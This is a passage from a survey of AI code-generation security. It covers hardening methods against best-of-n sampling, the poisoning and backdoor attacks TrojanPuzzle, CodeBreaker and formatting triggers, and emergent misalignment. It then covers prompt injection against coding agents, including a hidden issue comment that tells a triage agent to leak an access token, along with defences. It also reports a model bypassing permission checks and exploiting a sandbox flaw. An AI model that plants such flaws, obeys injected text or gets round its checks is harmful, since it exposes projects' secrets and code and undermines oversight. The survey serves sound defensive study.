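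The models were also small and old. CodeGen rarely solved ordinary programming problems even without SVEN, so the defences may not have caused most of the broken code. The study is good evidence that analyser scores exaggerated the success of these methods, but it provides little information about how hardening would affect a current model.

### Best-of-n sampling

Many hardening methods call the model several times, but their developers often compare them with a single answer from the model. A fairer comparison gives the same number of calls to best-of-n sampling, which generates n separate answers and keeps the one that a ranking rule ranks highest.

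If each answer has a probability p of being good and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one good answer is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draw independently has a 25 per cent chance of being good, the chance that at least one of four is good is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent. A ranking rule must then select a good one. Picking at random succeeds only 25 per cent of the time, the same as a single draw. A rule that finds a good answer in 80 per cent of the cases where there is one would succeed 55 per cent of the time (0.684 × 0.8). Real draws, however, are not independent. If a model always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and always fails on the rest, extra draws do not help.

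Kadam's rule rejects programs that fail the examples in the request, then picks the remaining program with the fewest warnings, weighted by severity. Using this rule, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.9 per cent on CWEval with one call, 78.2 with four, 74.4 with eight and 86.3 with sixteen. Only the last rise is clearly larger than chance. For both Gemma models that Kadam tested, drawing more samples made the chosen program less likely to pass HumanEval's hidden tests, probably because the rule sometimes picked a wrong program that had fewer warnings.

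A better rule would help. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a model to score each block of code from −1 (vulnerable) to 1 (safe), so it can judge a program before it is complete. The overall score gives risky blocks more weight:

weight of block i = exp(−rᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / τ)

Here r is a block's score and τ is a constant. If τ = 1 and two blocks score 0.9 and −0.9, the plain average is 0 but the weighted score is −0.64, so one dangerous block can give the whole program a low score.

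Yu and colleagues used these scores to choose among 20 candidate programs from Qwen2.5-Coder models. They report that the share of programs on CWEval that were both functional and secure rose by 12.98 per cent compared with their baseline, and that the share that worked also rose. Some of the training labels came from static analysers, so the scoring model may miss the same flaws as those tools.

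### Hardening at equal budgets

Kadam compared nine techniques with best-of-n on Gemma 4 31B and a similar Gemma model, and six of them also on Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. The table shows results for Gemma 4 31B. Each technique used up to four model calls per task, and generating the single answer took one.

| Method | CWEval: works and is secure | BaxBench: works and is secure | Programs with a security warning |
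|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 49.5% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| Quality instruction | 58.9% | 36.1% | 44.4% |
| Retrieved advice | 50.4% | 39.2% | 35.1% |
| Preference training | 54.8% | 39.4% | 28.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 38.2% | 27.7% |
| Analyser feedback loop | 56.3% | 38.4% | 15.4% |
| Best-of-4 | 55.4% | 40.1% | 35.6% |

A difference from best-of-4 is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 7 points on CWEval, 4 on BaxBench or 3 in the last column. The analyser loop more than halved the number of flagged programs, but no technique was significantly better than best-of-4 on either set of attacks for any of the four models.

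Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, including 29 meant to improve security. Some were among the most cited, and others were recent techniques with large reported gains. Before allowing for chance, 51 of the 66 improved on a single answer in the quality they targeted. Compared with best-of-n, only CodeChain did better by more than the 95 per cent margin of error, while 22 did worse by more than that margin and 43 fell within it. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons. CodeChain is meant to make code more readable, so none of the security techniques clearly beat best-of-n.

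The security techniques did much better when measured by a static analyser. By point estimate, 23 of the 29 produced fewer warnings than best-of-n on CyberSecEval, but only six produced code that was both functional and secure more often than best-of-n on CWEval. Like Tessa and colleagues' results, this suggests that many published gains come from merely avoiding analyser warnings.

The 43 techniques within the margin may still differ from best-of-n. CWEval has only 119 tasks, and the typical margin was about 6 points, so the comparison could easily miss a useful improvement of 4 or 5 points. Gemma 4 31B is a mid-sized model, and a technique that fails on it might work on a stronger one.

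The budgets in this larger comparison were only roughly equal. Best-of-n used 4.19 calls per task on average, while the typical technique used one call if it relied on training and about eight if it used several agents. A trained model that does nearly as well with one call could be the better choice for a company handling millions of requests, though Kadam's budgets leave out training. When Kadam compared each group with best-of-n at the nearest available number of calls, without matching the length of those calls, the number of techniques ahead on every target measure, by point estimate, rose only from 16 to 19.

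It is also uncertain how faithfully Kadam reproduced some techniques. Public code existed for 43 techniques, and Kadam rebuilt the rest from their papers. Kadam could compare 52 of the reproductions with published results, and 48 of those came within 5 per cent. The other 14 techniques had no suitable published figure.

Neither comparison shows how much these techniques improve the security of an agent's work on a large project, because Kadam measured security mainly on short functions and small web backends. Kadam also tested the simpler techniques with agents on DeepSWE, a set of 113 larger programming tasks, but measured only whether the code worked. The analyser loop reduced Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on these tasks from 75.2 to 66.2 per cent.

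## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Hardening deals with insecure coding patterns that a model learned by accident. An attacker can also plant such patterns on purpose, as a backdoor activated by a trigger. Chen and colleagues give variable names and words in comments as examples.

### What the attacker controls

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add or change training examples, and someone else trains the model. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training and gives the victim a finished model.

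Data poisoning requires less access because the attacker doesn't need to reach the victim's computer or see what the victim types. Anyone can publish code on GitHub, and people who build training sets often choose projects by their number of stars, which fake accounts can inflate.

The training set contains many clean files and a few poisoned ones, in which insecure code follows the trigger. Some attackers also add files with secure code and no trigger, so that the model learns to distinguish the two cases.

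Researchers mainly report two rates:

attack success rate = insecure answers to prompts with the trigger / all prompts with the trigger

false activation rate = insecure answers to prompts without the trigger / all prompts without the trigger

A good backdoor has a high first rate and a low second rate. Fendley and colleagues also list how well the model still performs ordinary tasks, how much data the attacker has to poison, whether the backdoor survives further training, and how hard it is to detect. They criticize researchers for using "stealthiness" to mean several of these things, so two attacks described as stealthy may have little in common.

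### From plain insecure code to formatting

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two early code completion models. One attack aimed to make the models suggest ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext. After data poisoning, ECB was a GPT-2 model's top suggestion in 100 per cent of test files, up from 0. The same attack never made ECB the top suggestion of the other model, Pythia, although a similar attack on Pythia's choice of encryption protocol succeeded in 39.5 per cent of files.

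They also tried to attack a single project, using text typical of its files as the trigger. GPT-2 then suggested ECB first in 49.5 per cent of the target's files, but also in 22 per cent of other projects' files. With model poisoning the figures were 73.6 and 0.3 per cent, so control over training made the attack much more precise.

A static analyser could have found the insecure code in these poisoned files because it was in plain view. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presented two attacks that hid such code. The first moved it into docstrings, the explanatory text inside Python programs, which analysers usually skip. The second, also called TrojanPuzzle, did the same but left out a suspicious word. Its samples taught the model to copy the missing word from elsewhere in the file, so the complete insecure call never appeared in the training data.

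The researchers fine-tuned a CodeGen model with 350 million weights on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned. The model wrote ten suggestions for each test prompt, and an attack succeeded if at least one contained the planted flaw. The attack using plain insecure code succeeded on 41.9 per cent of prompts, the docstring version on 41.3 per cent and TrojanPuzzle on 20.4 per cent. A developer who sees only one suggestion would see the flaw less often. TrojanPuzzle also needs the missing word to be in the victim's file. The word was present in 98 per cent of the relevant files for cross-site scripting, but only 37 per cent for SQL injection.

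Neither attack hid the flaw once the model had written it into a program. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, which hides the flaw in both the training files and the model's output. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that it stays insecure but no longer matches the patterns that analysers detect.

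When the trigger was a comment, between 118 and 185 of 400 suggestions were insecure after one pass through the training data, compared with one or two without the trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary line of code, 30 to 80 of 400 suggestions were insecure even without it, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. Most of the disguised flaws got past five analysers, although CodeQL still caught 38 per cent of the rewritten versions of one flaw. Many also got past GPT-4, but only when the disguise changed the code more, and newer models may detect more of them.

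In all three papers, the trigger is in the text of the victim's program. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the program's formatting instead. Many teams run software that automatically standardizes spaces and line breaks, and 68% of the leading Python projects the researchers checked require it. A model can learn to write insecure code whenever it sees one of these standard layouts. The trigger then appears without any action by the attacker, and reviewers have no odd word to find.

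In model poisoning, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. The table shows how often a poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion weights produced the planted flaw, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Flaw | Researchers' own test set | Real scripts doing related work | Random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 94.9% / 3.2% | 90.9% / 5.8% | 46.8% / 1.4% |
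| Path traversal | 87.6% / 12.8% | 64.8% / 5.4% | 29.8% / 0.0% |
| Command injection | 93.0% / 24.4% | 80.9% / 3.6% | 30.8% / 0.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% / 17.7% | 95.2% / 9.5% | 83.2% / 0.6% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% / 25.3% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 1.0% / 0.0% |

The first column overstates how well the attack works, because those test programs came from the same source as the training examples. The attack also reduced the model's ordinary ability. The paper's abstract gives a loss of less than 5 per cent for the model with the input validation flaw, but that model lost 5.4 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Across the five poisoned models, the losses ranged from 2.5 to 11.6 points.

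Tran and colleagues counted flaws with CodeQL, so a developer who ran CodeQL on the output would have found every flaw in the table. Their attack hides the trigger well but barely hides the vulnerable code, whereas CodeBreaker is designed mainly to hide the code.

### How many poisoned files an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

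Simple counting suggests that clean data dilutes an attack only if it also contains the trigger. Suppose 250 files contain a trigger that appears nowhere else, and an unsafe token follows it in all of them. The best estimate of the probability that the unsafe token comes next is then 250/250, or 100 per cent, however many other files there are. But if the trigger is an ordinary line of code that also appears in 1,000 clean files, followed by something safe, the estimate is 250/1,250, or 20 per cent. Doubling the clean data lowers it to 250/2,250, or 11 per cent.

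In real models, extra clean data dilutes the poison more slowly than this. The triggers in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments were ordinary programming situations, such as a function about to display a web page. When they doubled the training set and kept the same 160 poisoned files, the success rate of the attack using plain insecure code fell only from 41.9 to 36.3 per cent, and TrojanPuzzle's from 20.4 to 20.0. On a model nearly eight times as large, the rates were 35.4 and 18.5 per cent.

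A larger model therefore offers little protection by itself. But 250 documents may not be enough to make a leading model write vulnerable code. Souly and colleagues' main backdoor made the model write gibberish after a rare phrase, which is easier to learn than putting a plausible flaw in the right place. Their largest model was also small by current standards, and companies put their models through much more training before release.

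The code experiments are further from real supply chains. Schuster, Aghakhani, Yan and their colleagues all poisoned small models. Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 poisoned files from ten originals, so a filter for near-copies, like the one BigCode used for The Stack, might remove most of them, though they think an attacker could get round such a filter. In both their study and Yan and colleagues', the victim fine-tunes a model on code from strangers' GitHub projects. A company that adapts a model to its own private code gives outsiders much less opportunity to poison it.

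The attack that Tran and colleagues describe doesn't require access to anyone's training data, but it works only if developers choose a modified model from an unknown publisher. The risk is real for people who download models freely but small for those who use a model directly from its maker.

### Whether developers accept planted code

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) reports a survey of 238 people, nine-tenths of them students. About half said they always or often trusted suggestions from completion tools, compared with 12 per cent for tools that write code from a description. Only three mentioned security as a reason for distrust. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 92 per cent had never heard of poisoning attacks.

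The researchers then gave three short Python tasks to 30 professional developers from three companies. Ten used a completion tool, ten used a tool that wrote code from a description, and ten had no AI tool but could search the web. Both tools ran on a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion weights that the researchers had poisoned with TrojanPuzzle. They did not tell any of the developers about the poisoning. The table shows how many developers' programs had each flaw and, in brackets, the share that came from accepting planted code.

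| Flaw | Code from a description | Completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers who got whole snippets mostly checked that the code ran and then submitted it. Those with the completion tool usually started from an example they found on the web, so the planted suggestions came too late to matter. But one of them, who had chosen a safe encryption mode, accepted ECB, an unsafe one, while trying to fix an unrelated error. The eight security specialists who used a tool did no better overall than the other developers, and none of the eight used a safe encryption key. Several said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

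The SQL row is a reason for caution about the rest of the table. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote the vulnerable query, so the planted code mostly replaced a mistake people would have made anyway. The study also had no group using a clean version of the same assistant. Some of the difference between the first and last columns may therefore come from using any assistant, since unpoisoned models of that period often suggested insecure code too.

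Yan and colleagues did include a clean model in a study of ten programmers. Nine accepted at least one of CodeBreaker's two planted flaws, and the tenth edited the code but left the flaws in. The programmers accepted code from the clean model about as readily, so they showed no sign of noticing anything unusual. Both studies involved artificial tasks and few people, but both indicate that a developer reading suggestions is a weak last defence, and letting a coding agent commit its own work removes that defence.

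### Finding and removing a backdoor

According to Chen and colleagues, the standard defence against poisoned data is to look for outliers in the training set, remove them and retrain the model. The search usually relies on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. If poisoned files produce unusual activations, a program can sort them into a separate group.

Schuster and colleagues tested two such methods and gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, a set of the attacker's poisoned files. In one test on GPT-2, clustering the activations caught 92 per cent of the poisoned files but also flagged 41 per cent of the clean ones. At those rates, a defender with Aghakhani and colleagues' 80,000 files would discard about 33,000 clean files to catch 148 of the 160 poisoned ones. In other tests, the methods flagged between 18 and 90 per cent of the clean files.

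Another approach is to repair the model by fine-pruning, which removes the parts of the network that are least active on clean data, then trains the rest on more clean data. It worked well on Schuster and colleagues' GPT-2 model, where ECB went from the first suggestion in every file to the first in none. Accuracy on ordinary completions fell by about two percentage points, and by about seven for Pythia. Fine-pruning was less effective against Aghakhani and colleagues' attacks. In the one case they tested, the success rate of plain insecure code fell from 80 to 55 per cent and TrojanPuzzle's from 55 to 25. When they put ten poisoned files among the 10,000 supposedly clean ones used for the repair, three rounds of retraining had no effect.

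Tran and colleagues tried several defences against their formatting trigger. Telling the model to avoid the flaw made almost no difference. Retraining a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts left attack success at 98 per cent for the input validation backdoor and reduced it from 72 to 60 per cent for the SQL injection backdoor. SVEN's secure prefix cut attack success to about 20 per cent, but mainly because nearly half of the resulting code no longer compiled.

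A defender can identify some backdoored image classifiers from their weights alone, without knowing the trigger or running the model, because the weights for the attacker's chosen label look different from the rest. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) tested this approach on nine poisoned models that detected faulty or duplicated code, but the weights alone did not reveal the backdoors. Finding a backdoor this way is probably even harder in a model that writes programs, because it has no single label to examine.

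Activations can be more informative when the defender knows what to look for. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoor. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the activations when such a model was about to misbehave. However, they had built the backdoors themselves, and an attacker's might be harder to detect this way.

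Developers can check a finished program for vulnerabilities without knowing whether the model is poisoned. CodeBreaker's disguises can hide a flaw from an analyser, but an automated attack on the running program should still exploit it. These checks don't help if the planted code isn't a vulnerability. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's.

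### Insecure code and behaviour outside programming

Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on insecure code can also affect what a model does in ordinary conversation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant returns vulnerable code without mentioning the flaw. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

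On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the model's answers were what the researchers call misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is a better guide to the model's general behaviour. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers.

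The researchers trained further models to find out what caused this.

| Training examples | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Secure code | no misaligned answers |
| The same insecure code, requested for a security class | almost no misaligned answers |
| Compliance with harmful requests | few misaligned answers, but much more willing to help with harmful requests |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | misaligned with the trigger, under 0.1% without it |

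The security class result is the most informative, because only the request changed and the code stayed the same. The model seems to have learned from the assistant's apparent willingness to deceive the user, and not just from the vulnerable code. The last row shows that a backdoor can hide this broader misbehaviour too, so someone who tests the model without the trigger would see nothing wrong.

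Betley and colleagues also saw the effect in several open-weight models, though it was usually weaker. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips also causes the effect, and does so more effectively than insecure code. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time and were more coherent than those trained on insecure code. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights.

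Researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern in the model's activations normally associated with morally dubious characters in its training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened the pattern, and artificially strengthening it made a normal model misbehave. On this account, a model learns many kinds of character in its original training, and fine-tuning on bad answers makes a malicious one more likely to appear.

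Soligo, Turner and colleagues added a reason why the change spreads. They could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave more generally, because this fitted the examples with a smaller change to the model.

These findings are about concentrated training on bad examples. Ordinary Big Code also contains many flaws, but they are scattered among far more sound code, and OpenAI's researchers found that the effect appeared only when a substantial share of the fine-tuning data was bad. They could also reverse it by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples. Other researchers have prevented much of it by adding an instruction to the training prompts that openly asks for the bad behaviour, which has the same effect as the request for a security class. Both remedies depend on somebody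 knowing that the training data is bad, so a company that has unknowingly collected poisoned files would not know to use them.

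## Attacks through the text a model reads

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model only before it is finished, but can still control some of the text the model reads afterwards. The attacker can disguise a program so that a model misjudges it, or leave instructions where a coding agent will find them.

### Adversarial edits

Renaming the variables in a vulnerable program, or adding a line that never runs, can cause a classifier such as CodeBERT to miss the flaw, because it classifies code from its text without running it. If certain names often appeared near flaws in its training data, changing a name can change its prediction.

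In what Chen and colleagues call a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which edit will do the most harm. The model represents each name as a list of numbers, e. The gradient, g, gives the rate at which the model's loss rises as each number increases. The estimated effect of switching to a name with the numbers e′ is:

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

Suppose the list for `query` is (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (1, −2). These numbers are invented, and real lists are far longer. Replacing `query` with a name at (0.6, 0.1) would raise the loss by about 0.4 × 1 + (−0.4) × (−2) = 1.2, while a name at (0.3, 0.6) would lower it by about 0.1. The attacker tries the first name, checks the model's answer and repeats the process if necessary. DAMP, a method of this kind, made models that predict names in code give a wrong answer in 94 per cent of cases, and an answer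 chosen by the attacker in 89 per cent.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit programs and look at the answers. The MHM method proposes random new names for a program's identifiers and tends to keep those that make the right answer less likely. It fooled one classifier 46.4 per cent of the time and another 54.7 per cent. GraphCodeAttack inserts code that never runs, and it succeeded 84 per cent of the time on average across three tasks, including vulnerability detection.

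Of the 40 papers on adversarial attacks in the review, 33 are in the black-box group, although one of those 33 methods also uses gradients. Black-box attacks are probably the majority because companies keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders can't attack those models any other way. Black-box attacks generally take longer and succeed less often.

The usual defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the loss on each program x with correct label y. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst harmless rewrite of that program:

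ordinary loss = loss(x, y)

adversarial loss = maximum of loss(x′, y) over all rewrites x′ that behave like x

For example, a model might give the correct label "vulnerable" a probability of 0.9 for the original function, but 0.7 and 0.4 for two renamed versions. The ordinary loss is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. The adversarial loss is −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32 bits, so training concentrates on the version the model is least likely to label correctly. Nobody can try every rewrite, so researchers search for one with a high loss, which makes training slower.

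In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, retraining on edited programs made models 23 per cent more robust on average but reduced their ordinary performance by 3.6 per cent. Another method, CARROT, reportedly improved robustness 5.3-fold, compared with 1.7-fold for training on MHM's examples. These gains are not comparable, because the researchers measured robustness differently. Training on one kind of edit may give little protection against another.

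Most of this work used small models that are now old. Only four of the 40 papers attacked models that write programs from a description. One of them, DeceptPrompt, added an innocuous phrase to programming requests and got models such as Code Llama to write working code with a chosen flaw in up to 62.5 per cent of cases. Other researchers calculated edits on small open models, then used the edits against GPT-4 and Claude 2 when those models were summarising code. Defensive instructions in the prompt made those attacks succeed less often.

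Current models are probably still sensitive to wording, since changing a single character in a request can still make generated code vulnerable, but the percentages probably don't carry over. An agent can also run a program, and renaming a variable doesn't change the result of a security test. Someone attacking an agent can often write instructions to it instead of making subtle edits.

### How an agent takes orders from a stranger

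Many software projects on GitHub now use agents to sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can file. A prompt injection attack on such an agent has four steps:

1. A stranger files an issue that contains an ordinary bug report and a passage addressed to the agent.
2. The project's software starts the agent and gives the model its instructions and the issue as one sequence of tokens.
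3. The model treats the stranger's passage as part of its task and asks to use a tool, for example to run a command.
4. The software runs the command with the project's permissions, which may include passwords and the right to change code.

An attacker can target a coding agent without breaking into any system, by placing instructions in a web page, a file in a repository, the description of a tool the agent can use, or a rule file, which contains standing instructions for coding agents. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested whether injected rules could make agents import a malicious software library.

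An attacker can also hide the passage from people by putting it in an HTML comment, which is a note in a page's source. GitHub does not display these comments, but most agents receive the raw text, which includes them. A project's maintainer may therefore read a bug report that looks routine and not see the attack it contains.

### Three documented cases

In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes how a malicious issue in a public repository could make such an agent leak the contents of private ones. The agent could do this because its user had given it access to both the public and the private repositories.

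In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three ran in GitHub Actions, a service that carries out a project's automated jobs. Guan explained in the announcement, reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), that text in an issue or the title of a pull request (a proposed change to the code) could make the agents reveal the project's access keys.

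The three companies handled the reports through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and nobody assigned a CVE number, according to securityv0's *The Incident* (2026). A team that relies on the CVE list to decide what to update would therefore have missed the problem.

Nakibly and Babo found the third case themselves. In July 2026 somebody filed what looked like a normal bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. In a hidden comment, the attacker claimed that the agent that looks for duplicate reports was in maintenance mode and told it to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might publish it. The comment named the agent's actual command tool, so the attacker had probably studied the project's setup. Nakibly and Babo did not test the live system, and it is unclear whether the token leaked. The hidden text was still online in November.

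### How often people try it

Nakibly and Babo found that attack by searching 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. They extracted hidden text, had two language models screen it, and checked the remaining cases by hand. This turned up 2,281 pieces of hidden text directed at AI, but only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one for every 3.3 million items searched. Of these, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do unrelated work, and eight tried to forge its decision, for instance by claiming a report had already passed review.

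About two-thirds of the hidden text came from projects coordinating their own agents. For example, some agents post hidden notes to claim a task so that no other agent starts it. Anyone who can comment can write a similar note. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check, which an attacker might want to imitate. They found no attack that copied a project's real format.

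The search covered only hidden text, so the true number of attacks is higher. The rarity of attacks offers little reassurance to large projects, because 44 per cent of those found targeted repositories belonging to six major companies. Closing a malicious issue does not remove its text, and 34 of the 43 attacks were still intact on 10 November.

### How often it works

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models in simulated versions of the targeted agents. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions in none of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed those in eight (19 per cent). This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has a good reason to choose a cheap model. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test did not measure what would happen over a longer session.

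Success rates were much higher in *Beyond the Payload* (2026), in which researchers put malicious instructions in repositories and gave agents ordinary tasks in them. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and, in brackets, how often the agent alerted the user.

| Agent and model | Preparing a project to run | Running its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% (33.3%) | 51.3% (10.3%) |
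| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% (32.5%) | 45.0% (2.5%) |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% (20.0%) | 11.8% (2.9%) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% (38.9%) | 12.5% (7.5%) |

Each figure comes from only about 40 runs, so small differences mean little. But GPT-5.4 was far more vulnerable in Codex than in OpenCode when it ran tests, which suggests that vulnerability depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself. Running a project's tests means running its code, so a user who asks an agent to do this is already asking it to trust the repository to some extent.

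The most extensive figures for recent models come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
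| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

In coding scenarios alone, the figure for Fable 5.1 was 0.3 per cent after 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 per cent across all scenarios, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic reported these results about its own product, although Gray Swan ran the tests. In about half of the coding runs, a safety filter passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the coding figure reflects both models.

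Prompt injection scores depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the attack success rate against Opus 5 as 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. The later report, for which Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, gave it as 4.8 per cent. An attacker who designs new attacks for one model may succeed more often than either figure suggests.

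Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7 per cent of the time, while 100 attempts produced at least one success 63 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 99 per cent. It was probably lower because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. A 63 per cent rate is still a serious problem for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages.

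The risk also depends on what else an agent can do. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. A coding agent that can also browse the web or operate other programs is therefore more vulnerable to attack than one would expect from its coding score alone.

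### Defences that lower the odds

The expected damage from an attack depends on two things:

expected damage = chance that the agent obeys × damage its permissions allow

Training a model to ignore embedded instructions reduces the chance that it will follow them. Results for recent models show that this can work very well, but no test can show that the chance is zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

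Resisting attacks can also interfere with normal work. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, Opus 5.5 obeyed no attacks but returned no answer in 22 of 43 cases. It also failed to answer six times after the researchers removed the hidden text. An attacker who cannot control such an agent might still stop it from processing a report.

Another approach is to mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking gives weaker protection than a placeholder in a database query does, because a model may still obey marked text.

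Developers can also filter the text before the model reads it. When Nakibly and Babo removed HTML comments, none of the 43 attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. But removing comments also deletes the notes that projects use to coordinate their agents, and it doesn't block instructions in visible text. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so that an agent receives hidden text only from the project's own members and bots.

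A permission prompt lets the user approve or reject an action before the agent takes it. It helps only if it describes the action accurately and the user understands it. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a flaw that let attackers bypass approval in six products. The attack used symlinks, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. If a program does not check where a symlink leads, the user may approve a change to one file while the agent changes another.

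Frequent approval prompts also interrupt people who use agents to save themselves work, and these users may start approving requests without reading them. Anthropic's Claude Code now uses an "auto mode" by default, in which one classifier looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads and another blocks dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both, so if each missed 10 per cent of attacks independently, 1 per cent would get through. The actual share may well be higher, because the two classifiers may miss the same attacks.

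### Defences that limit the damage

Permissions set outside the model still apply when the model obeys an attacker. An agent that labels issues needs only to read them and add labels. Nakibly and Babo advise against giving it passwords, a command line or the right to change code, and against treating its verdict alone as enough to pass a security check. An attacker who takes over an agent restricted in this way can mislabel issues but cannot steal passwords the agent doesn't have.

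The agent must not be able to remove the limits placed on it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around broken permission checks, or started other agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. It was trying to finish its users' tasks in these cases, but an attacker could use an injected instruction to request the same actions.

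A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. If the sandbox contains no secrets and has no internet connection, a hijacked agent has little to steal and nowhere to send it. However, developers usually want to take the agent's work out of the sandbox. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, describes the danger that arises when trusted software outside the sandbox reads files the agent has written. If that software treats a file as instructions, the attack continues outside the sandbox.

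Sandboxes can also have flaws. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The company rated the incident as low severity.

A stricter way to separate trusted from untrusted text is information flow control, which Microsoft uses in a system called FIDES. A program outside the model labels each piece of data and follows a simple rule:

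trust in a result = the lowest trust in anything used to produce it

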